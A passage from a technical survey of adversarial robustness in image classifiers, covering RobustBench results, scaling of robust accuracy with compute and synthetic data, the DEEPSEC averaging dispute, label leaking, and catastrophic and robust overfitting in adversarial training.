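Even a 100-step PGD attack missed 1.6 to 4.3 points of the errors that AutoAttack found. The best of these models is close to the top of the ImageNet leaderboard, where *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a MeanSparse version of Swin-L with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The 62.12% may be slightly too high, because BPDA lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the research.

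### What drove the rise

Network size and training data both affect robust accuracy, as shown by RobustBench entries that come from the same paper and differ mainly in one of the two. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 58.5% for the smallest, an 18-layer network, 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10, and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) kept the network fixed at WideResNet-70-16 and added training images from outside CIFAR-10, which raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%.

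CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Since 2021, most of the gains in accuracy under attack have come from training on extra images from image generators, which can supply as many as there is compute to train on.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, which they scored with FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). They then fitted a formula to the loss on test images. For perfect synthetic images it reduces to

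$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. Neither affects $E$. Poorer images raise $E$ and also change how much additional data helps.

The formula also gives the best way to use a fixed amount of computation. With good synthetic images, network size and dataset size should each grow roughly as the square root of the computation, so with a hundred times the computation, both should be about ten times larger.

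By this standard the previous leader, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters with the same computation but more images, and it scored 71.59%, compared with the leader's 70.69%. The formula predicted an improvement that they then obtained, which is good evidence for it. Their record of 73.71% also took more computation, over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

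### The estimated ceiling

Extending the fitted curve gives an accuracy under attack of about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance at about 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ operations. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to set their record, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024.

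The human figure comes from a small study. AutoAttack fooled the paper's best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team, and GPT-4 separately, tried to label the altered versions of those images. The three people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly.

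Some of the altered images no longer showed what their label said. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. Under that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had turned the picture into a fairly clear image of another class. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

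These tests usually assume that a change within ε leaves the correct label unchanged. That assumption therefore fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images when the attack targets this model, and some of the answers counted as errors in robust accuracy are reasonable readings of the altered images. Excluding those 727 images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the attack still succeeds on about a fifth of the remaining images.

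The two estimates of 90% agree closely, but they are not equally certain. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only three labellers, all from the research team. They also labelled images made to fool the network rather than people. The ceiling for networks is extrapolated far beyond the data and applies to one family of networks trained with one recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues look to better algorithms and architectures to reduce the compute required. The forecast is best read as a strong argument against relying on scale alone.

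### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's for comparison. Bunzel added this figure for the models on RobustBench. The closest comparison is with an ordinary network of the same architecture, but for about half the models nobody had published that network's accuracy, so Bunzel used a network with a related architecture.

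| Benchmark | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

The gap to the best ordinary model reflects both the accuracy lost to adversarial training and the advantage of a better architecture, so the matched columns are the ones to use. They are still averages over models from several years. On CIFAR-10, defended models published in 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 93.2% for those published in 2023.

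For the strongest recent models, the measured gap in clean accuracy is much smaller. The 2023 model with 93.25% clean accuracy is about two points below the most similar network trained without adversarial training, a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34%. But the WideResNet-40-8 result dates from 2016, and the 2023 model was trained with 50 million synthetic images. An ordinary network trained with the same images might exceed 95.34%, in which case adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than this comparison shows.

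Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Take the ordinary CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, with 94.78% on clean images and nothing under attack, and the leader, with 93.68% and 73.71%. If a share $p$ of all images comes from a white-box attacker, the two models are equally accurate overall when

$$94.78(1-p) = 93.68(1-p) + 73.71p$$

which gives $p$ of about 1.5%. Above that share the defended model makes fewer errors. For Mądry and colleagues' model the break-even share is about 15%. Against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists, with 99.5% clean accuracy, the leader breaks even at about 7%. These figures assume that the ordinary model fails on every attacked image and that all errors cost the same.

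Researchers are still trying to reduce the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images so close to a decision boundary that a tenth of the usual ε can fool the network. They found that attacking these images less strongly during training hardly changed robustness and could improve clean accuracy, so their method, RAAT, uses weaker attacks on them. RAAT also makes two variants of each image, for instance by cropping or flipping it, attacks both and blends the results. A second term in the loss penalises the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked variants.

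On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT raised clean accuracy from the 82.92% of plain PGD training to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, so RAAT closes less than a tenth of the gap in clean accuracy. It beats the best earlier method that Wang and colleagues re-ran by about a quarter of a percentage point on each measure, which is no larger than the variation between their training runs. The gain on both measures is still of interest because most adjustments, such as changing the weight in TRADES, raise one and lower the other.

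### Robust accuracy and the images a network accepts

Researchers still disagree about why so much accuracy is missing. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric answer. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats, but also any pattern of coloured static that the network confidently labels "cat". They hypothesise that in ordinary networks the set is so large that every image, whatever it shows, is close to some member of it.

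They sample the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. After many repetitions they measure in how many independent directions the resulting images vary. One of their two measures is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along perpendicular directions. Three directions with variances 1, 1 and 1 give $d = 9/3 = 3$. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give $d = 144/102$, or about 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

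Real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class have a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class have a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Across 18 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracy from 0% to over 70%, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. It was about 250 for the most robust networks, still some 25 times that of real photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140, produced samples that people could recognise as deer, dogs and horses. Almost everything else looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues found the same downward trend among ImageNet models.

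The correlation shows that robust networks differ from ordinary ones even on inputs far from any photograph, where nobody trained them to behave differently. A network with 70% robust accuracy can still confidently label static. The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the vulnerability, because the study did not lower the dimension directly and check whether robustness improved. Adversarial training could instead produce both the robustness and the smaller sets. The 18 networks are also not independent cases, since many share an architecture and a training recipe, and the more robust ones tend to be larger or to have had more data.

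The sampling method also makes the result harder to interpret, because it starts from random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough for an ordinary network to label noise "cat" with confidence, the samples are still almost pure noise, and their dimension will be close to 3,072 for that reason alone. Salvatore and colleagues take it as further confirmation that the distance from noise to the set grows as the set's dimension falls, but the two findings may largely measure the same thing. The threshold of 0.9 may also contribute, because robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to photographs they label correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. The same threshold therefore picks out a more extreme set of images in a robust network.

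To connect dimension with vulnerability, they also analyze a simplified case in which the set is a randomly positioned ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The simplified case therefore explains why the set gets closer as its dimension rises, but not how an attacker could reach it. Real attacks are also easier, because they only have to change the top label, not reach a probability of 0.9.

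Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness will require networks whose classes match human ones much more closely. But robust networks can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated images to make pairs of robust ImageNet models disagree, then showed them to 60 people and 17 other robust models. The models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

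## Averages over many attacks and what they hide

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Many comparisons of defences instead run a list of attacks and average the results. The average gain from a defence is the mean accuracy over a list of attacks with the defence, minus the mean over the same list without it. With $K$ attacks, and $A_k$ for the accuracy under attack $k$,

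$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k^{\text{after}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k^{\text{before}}$$

Take an invented test with 100 images and three attacks, before and after adversarial training:

| Attack | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20 | 70 |
| BIM | 0 | 60 |
| PGD | 0 | 50 |
| Mean of the three | 6.7 | 60 |
| Correct under all three | 0 | 45 |

After training, the classifier labels 50 images correctly under PGD, but FGSM or BIM fools it on five of those, so it labels 45 correctly under all three attacks. Training raises average accuracy by 53.3 points and worst-case accuracy by 45. If an attacker can try all three attacks on each image and use whichever works, the classifier's accuracy is 45%, compared with the average of 60%.

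If a fourth attack, under a different norm, leaves only 5 images correct after training, the mean is still 46.25, which looks like a fairly good defence. But worst-case accuracy is at most 5%, because it counts only images that are classified correctly under all four attacks.

The mean also depends on how many similar attacks are on the list. BIM and PGD differ only in their starting point, so listing both counts nearly the same threat twice. If the tester adds another variant of BIM that also leaves 60 images correct, the mean rises from 46.25 to 49, although the classifier hasn't changed. Averaging within each norm first, and then across norms, would give 32.5. Adding an attack can never raise worst-case accuracy.

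### DEEPSEC and its replayed attacks

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), one of the largest comparisons of this kind, tested 13 defences against 16 attacks, including BIM and PGD, using 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three of the defences were forms of adversarial training. Naive adversarial training (NAT) uses one-step attacks, ensemble adversarial training adds altered images computed on other networks, and PGD adversarial training (PAT) is the method of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, NAT had the highest average accuracy of all the defences.

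Carlini (2019) says in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that this ranking was wrong. White-box attacks had already shown NAT to be less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' method under every norm. Carlini also raised the objections in public threads on DEEPSEC's code repository, where the DEEPSEC team replied.

The most serious objection is that the DEEPSEC team used transfer attacks but described the setting as white-box. The team altered images by attacking an undefended network, then tested every defended network on those same images.

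Replaying saved images inflates the average gain. The team kept only images that had fooled the undefended network, so accuracy before the defence is zero and the average accuracy they report equals the average gain. Between the two measurements, however, the defence is added and the attack loses access to the network under test, so the gain reflects both changes. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replay would have nearly doubled the apparent gain compared with white-box PGD.

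Replay may also explain why NAT ranked first. If replayed images are barely harder to classify than clean ones, as they were for Mądry and colleagues' network, then ranking defences by their accuracy on replayed images is almost the same as ranking them by clean accuracy, which favours weaker forms of adversarial training.

Carlini's analogy in the thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019) is a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. All existing malware would fail on it, but the computer would be no more secure, because attackers could rewrite their malware.

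The team replied that they had stated their assumption near the beginning of the paper, which was that the attacker knows the network but is unaware of any defence. They added that an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. The last point is true, but it does not justify testing defences by replaying examples made for the undefended network. Ordinary PGD can be run on the defended network without any special strategy, and the team noted that their code could do this for most defences if the user swapped one model file. Carlini accepted that the results were useful for understanding transfer attacks and asked the team to mention this limit wherever they drew a general conclusion. At least one conference speaker had already quoted DEEPSEC as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting.

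Keeping only the images that had fooled the undefended network also makes the scores for different attacks incomparable. One attack, LLC, takes a single step towards the label the network ranks least likely, and ILLC repeats that step. LLC had fooled the undefended network on only 134 images, while ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000. Against PAT, DEEPSEC reports a success rate of 39% for LLC, or about 52 images, and 16.3% for ILLC, or 163 images. LLC's rate is more than twice as high even though it fooled PAT on fewer images, and the average gives both percentages equal weight.

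### Mixed norms and weak attacks

DEEPSEC's average also mixes attacks with different limits. Besides L∞ attacks, it includes attacks under the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images, and the L0 norm, the number of values changed. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% means the attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random (L∞ with 50% probability, L2 with 45% and L0 with 5%) and then a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. With these weights, a defence could fail on every image under L0 attacks, score 63% under all the others, and still average 60%.

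Most defences are designed to withstand perturbations only up to a stated size. PAT was designed only for L∞ attacks, up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10. DEEPSEC tested CIFAR-10 networks at 0.1 and 0.2, and some of its other tests went up to 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. No classifier could pass that test, so failing it carries no information about the defence. DEEPSEC also reports that attacks on MNIST succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2. A properly run attack cannot do worse with the larger limit, because every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

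Several of the attacks were weaker than they should have been. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reports a 30.4% success rate for FGSM against the undefended network, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. BIM and PGD had success rates of 75.6% and 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%. A weak attack raises average accuracy but doesn't change worst-case accuracy if a stronger attack is also included.

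The results also varied by chance, and DEEPSEC gives no error bars. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks both vary that much, single runs of them have to differ by about 19 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance.

### The dispute over PGD training

Carlini found that DEEPSEC's version of PAT departed from Mądry and colleagues' method in three ways. DEEPSEC trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images instead of attacked images alone, used a much smaller network than the method requires, and trained its MNIST network for 20 epochs instead of 83.

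In the thread *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), the team admitted that they had mixed clean images into the training by mistake and promised to correct it. They argued that this should not have weakened the defence, because a clean image lies within the perturbation limit and is therefore harmless extra data. A clean image does lie within the limit, but it is usually close to the easiest version permitted, so including it in the loss takes weight away from the worst case. Mądry replied in the thread that mixing does produce less robust networks, citing the comparison by Tsipras and colleagues.

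The team defended the small network and short training as fair, since all 13 defences had the same architecture and training settings. This position is more reasonable, and Mądry agreed that a comparison can be valid with a fixed architecture and number of steps. But the other settings, such as the strength of the PGD attack used in training, then have to be tuned for the small network, because values chosen for a large one may work badly. Carlini answered that the need for a large network is one of the original paper's main findings, so using a small one weakens the method, and the weakened version should not be given the same name. DEEPSEC's result for PAT is therefore best read as applying only to small, briefly trained networks under replayed attacks.

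The repository's front page now mentions a restructuring of the code for readability, but no corrected results.

### What an average can still establish

The DEEPSEC team also defended averaging itself in the thread *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They agreed that security is in principle about the worst case, but argued that people also need a practical, statistical sense of it. For example, most people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although determined attackers can break both. They also pointed out that PAT is robust only within its limit. Carlini replied that worst-case accuracy already allows comparisons between imperfect defences. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031, Mądry and colleagues' network has a worst-case accuracy of about 45%, compared with 9% for PixelDefend, which tries to clean up an image before classifying it.

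The Windows comparison works for a user who faces whatever malware is in circulation. An average over attacks is likewise meaningful when the attacks arrive in known proportions and nobody adapts them to the defence. Such an average should weight each attack by how common it is, but DEEPSEC's weights depend on how many attacks researchers had published for each norm.

An average also limits the worst case. Suppose the mean accuracy over $K$ attacks on the same images is $m$, as a fraction. The share of images that survive all the attacks is then at most $m$ and at least $1 - K(1-m)$, because the attacks together fool the classifier on at most $K(1-m)$ of the images. If the mean is 99% over 16 attacks, at least 84% of images survive all of them. If the mean is 60%, the lower limit is below zero and guarantees nothing. A low average is therefore good evidence that a defence is weak, but only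 an average close to 100% is evidence that it is strong, and then only against the attacks tested.

### Averages over classes

Even the accuracy under a single attack is an average over classes of images, and adversarial training does not help all classes equally. In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) trained a ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, for ten more epochs on ten-step PGD images at ε = 0.03, then measured each class's accuracy on clean images and under a 40-step PGD attack. The spread below is the standard deviation of accuracy across classes, in percentage points.

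| Training | Clean accuracy | Spread | Accuracy under PGD | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 15.7 | 5.9% | 4.7 |
| Adversarial | 67.8% | 17.8 | 29.7% | 15.8 |
| Adversarial, with added labels | 73.3% | 16.8 | 67.3% | 15.3 |

Adversarial training raised mean accuracy under attack by 23.7 points and more than tripled the spread across classes. Accuracy is about 14% for a class one standard deviation below the new mean and about 45% for a class one standard deviation above it. People who rely on the classifier for a class at the lower end get much less protection than they would expect from the mean.

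Part of the increase in spread under attack follows from the higher mean accuracy. When a network fails on almost every attacked image, its accuracy is close to zero on every class, so the classes can't differ much. For percentages with mean $\mu$, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(100-\mu)}$, which is about 24 points for the ordinary network under attack and 46 for the adversarially trained one. The measured spread rises from 20% of that maximum to 35%, so adversarial training did make the classes more unequal under attack, though by less than the raw figures suggest. On clean images the same calculation gives 38–39% for both networks, so the larger spread there is no more than one would expect from the lower mean.

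The last row of the table shows Amerehi and Healy's remedy, which labels each attacked image with its alteration as well as its correct class. It more than doubled mean accuracy under attack but hardly changed the spread. The 67.3% figure is hard to accept because it exceeds the roughly 62% that the best ImageNet models on RobustBench reach under AutoAttack, even though the network is smaller and ε is almost twice as large. PGD was the only attack used to measure it, and masked gradients could produce such a result.

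### Attack ensembles in 2026

Newer ensembles take the worst result for each image and keep the norms apart. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, also drop the single ε. They use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Each attack $a$ returns a distance $d_a(x)$ for each image $x$, and the ensemble keeps the smallest. The accuracy at any limit ε is then the share of the $n$ test images whose smallest distance is greater than ε:

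$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\Big[\min_a d_a(x) > \varepsilon\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on three images with changes of 4, 10 and 12 levels, and another needs changes of 9, 6 and 15 levels on the same images. The smallest distances for the three images are then 4, 6 and 12. At a limit ε of 8 levels, the classifier gets two of the three images right under each attack alone, so its average accuracy is two thirds, but only the third image withstands both attacks. At a limit of 5 levels, two images withstand both. Calculating the accuracy against both attacks for every ε gives a curve instead of a single score.

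The attacks come from a pool of seven, which Scionis and colleagues also ran from random starting points and towards particular wrong labels. Running everything would be slow, so they chose how much computation to give each attack by repeatedly adding whatever brought the result closest to the full pool's for the least extra computation. They made this choice on 17 defended models and tested it on 13 others, at three levels of computation. More computation can only lower a model's curve, so a tester can reject a new defence after the lowest level if its curve is already below an existing defence's full-computation curve.

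Reporting accuracy separately for each norm shows differences that DEEPSEC's average would hide. At the usual limits on perturbation size, one CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ attacks keeps 51.5% accuracy under L∞ and 58.6% under L2, but only 4.7% under L1, which limits the sum of all the changes. The mean of the three is 38%, but an attacker who can choose the norm can reduce accuracy to 4.7% or less. Rankings also change between norms. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 under L∞ ranked 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

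Rankings also change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten different limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. Some reordering is inevitable, because at ε = 0 models are ranked by clean accuracy. Under L∞, they found that only one pair of models swapped places above the usual limit, so RobustBench's choice of ε matters less for L∞ than the number of moves suggests.

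They rank defences without choosing an ε by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which uses the most resistant model in the set for each image. This score is also an average, but over sizes of change rather than over attacks. They acknowledge that it does not show whether a defence is stronger against small changes or large ones, and recommend looking at the curve itself. The range can also include changes large enough to alter what a picture shows, which a classifier should no longer resist.

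For L∞ at the usual limit, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger than the most compute-intensive new ensemble. It reduced accuracy further on 8 of the 13 test models, with a mean difference over all 13 of 0.2 points. Under L2, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, by 1.5 points on average. All the attacks in the new pool follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could still appear robust. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack to guard against this, and Scionis and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks could be added to their pool too.

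## Tests outside the training conditions: where accuracy is not restored

Most of the networks so far were tested against the kind of attack they had trained on, with many small steps, an L∞ limit and the same ε. When one of these conditions changes, accuracy can fall towards that of an undefended network. Training can also fail if it uses too weak an attack or runs for too long.

### One-step attacks and label leaking

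A network trained only on one-step attacks may resist one-step attacks and little else. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images altered by a single step towards the label it ranked least likely. They then attacked it at ε = 16/255:

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
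| BIM towards the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The trained network is almost as accurate under its training attack as on clean images (77.6%), but under BIM it does slightly worse than the ordinary network. Training lowered the loss at the image that one full step produces, but BIM reaches other permitted images where the loss is still high. This weakness matters less when the attacker doesn't have the network's weights, because iterative attacks transfer less well between networks than single-step ones. Of the FGSM images that fooled one ordinary network, 56% also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start, compared with 46% for BIM and 13% for BIM aimed at the least likely label.

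After training on plain FGSM, which uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, the attack made images easier for the network to classify. At ε = 8/255, the network labelled 88.7% of FGSM images correctly, but only 76.6% of clean ones.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the step carries information about that label. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and a label $y$ of +1 or −1 makes this easy to see. The slope of its loss at pixel $i$ has the sign of $-y\,w_i$, so FGSM adds

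$$-\varepsilon\, y\, \operatorname{sign}(w_i)$$

to each pixel value. The added pattern is the same for every image except for its overall sign, and that sign gives away the label. The pattern is less regular for a deep network, but still regular enough for the network to exploit after training on many examples.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label. A network trained and tested on images moved one step towards the least likely label scored 72–73% under attack and 77.3% on clean images. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with an FGSM attack that uses the correct label, and suggest using the network's own predicted label instead. They also found leaking in Goodfellow and colleagues' original MNIST classifier, where it affected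 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. It had gone unnoticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leaking prevented.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is still attractive because it is so much cheaper than PGD training. *Fast is better than free* showed that it can produce real resistance to PGD if the step starts from a random point within the limit. But small changes to the recipe decide whether it works at all. These are CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 8/255 and attacked with 50-step PGD from ten starting points:

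| One-step training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step of 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The two failures are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to near zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Both failed recipes move nearly every pixel value to the edge of its permitted range, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A step of 16/255 has this effect from any starting point, after clipping. Stopping training just before the collapse partly restored accuracy under PGD, to 38.9% and 40.4% for the two recipes.

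FGSM works only if the loss keeps rising along its step. In an invented example, the loss on an image is 0.3, and it becomes 1.1, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2 after moving 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels in the FGSM direction. FGSM takes the full 8-level step and reaches a loss of 0.2, which is lower than on the clean image. PGD moves two levels at a time and finds the peak of 1.9. Training on the FGSM image does not remove that peak, and a network with such peaks has a very low training loss. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) also links the collapse to a loss that is no longer close to linear around each image. Two remedies are GradAlign, which penalises the network when the gradients at nearby points point in different directions, and N-FGSM, which adds more random noise before the step.

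*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods, most of them one-step, using the same small network and settings for each CIFAR dataset. Several nearly matched PGD training on CIFAR-10. LIET reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after 43 minutes of training, while the best PGD version reached 50.5% after 117 minutes. GradAlign and N-FGSM scored 48.0% and 47.8%, but GradAlign took nearly three times as long to train. Other methods were unreliable. ELLE averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would be consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where LIET scored 26.6%.

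Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in plain FGSM training, where accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Most of the drop happened between two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The direction of the training attack, which had been close to PGD's, became unrelated to it.

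Pan also kept a running average of the weights, $\bar w$, updated after each batch:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

After 100 batches the new weights make up only about 5% of this average, so a sudden change hardly affects it. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then tested weights along the straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Because the training loss is nearly flat there, its gradient does not push the weights back.

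The proposed guard follows from this. After each epoch, it measures accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images, and if the result is more than 8 points below the best so far, it resets the weights to their running average. Pan applied it to a new one-step method that penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images:

| CIFAR-10, four runs each | Runs that collapsed | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
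|---|---|---|
| Without the guard | 2 | 29.1% |
| With the guard | 0 | 50.45% |

The guarded score matches the best PGD version in Pan and Yao's comparison, at roughly half the training time. But the table overstates the evidence for the guard, because the guard reset the weights in only one of the four runs. Another run collapsed without the guard and survived with it, but no reset took place, so that difference must be due to chance. The run with the reset is better evidence. It finished at 50.6%, but with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later and the run ended at 7.9%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, with no detection, gave 50.0%. Pan notes that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The guard also did little for plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.3%, because the running average drifts there too.

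Other explanations concern what a collapsed network responds to. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which defeat the training attack without making the network robust. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern instead of the image's informative features, much as in label leaking. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, which describes how the weights reach the collapsed state and why training does not reverse the change.

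A weak test can miss the collapse. Pan found that after the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% because the network's gradients had become misleading.

### Robust overfitting

Training on multi-step PGD avoids the sudden collapse but can still go on too long. In ordinary deep learning, accuracy on test images usually improves or holds steady as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that accuracy on attacked test images peaks shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives accuracy under L∞ PGD at the peak and at the end of training. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

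| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The network fits the attacked images in its training set more and more closely, and part of what it learns does not apply to new images. Lin argues that this memorising of specific training patterns causes both robust and catastrophic overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting develops over many epochs and leaves a good part of the robustness in place. It also affects TRADES, whose accuracy under PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Larger networks reached higher accuracy under attack, but their accuracy still declined after its peak, and smoother learning-rate schedules only made the decline more gradual.

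The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some training images, attacks them after each epoch and keeps the weights that score best. With 1,000 images set aside, this gave a smaller CIFAR-10 network 53.1% under attack, against 53.3% for the best weights at any point in training. The alternatives did worse when Rice and colleagues trained to the end with each:

| Remedy, without early stopping | Accuracy under PGD at the end |
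|---|---|
| Penalty on the squares of the weights | 44.8% |
| Penalty on the sizes of the weights | 47.0% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 50.9% |
| Cutout (masking a patch of each image) | 51.2% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier | 52.9% |

With the extra images, accuracy varied widely from one epoch to the next. Choosing the best epoch raised it to 59.8%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone. Averaging the weights can also help. In Pan and Yao's comparison, where both versions used early stopping, averaging raised a PGD-trained model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered its clean accuracy by three points.

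Early stopping also changes the comparison between TRADES and plain PGD training, given earlier as 56.6% against 47.0%. Rice and colleagues kept the best epoch of plain PGD training and got 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. The published TRADES result also came from an early epoch, so most of its apparent advantage came from when training stopped, not from its loss function.

### Larger limits

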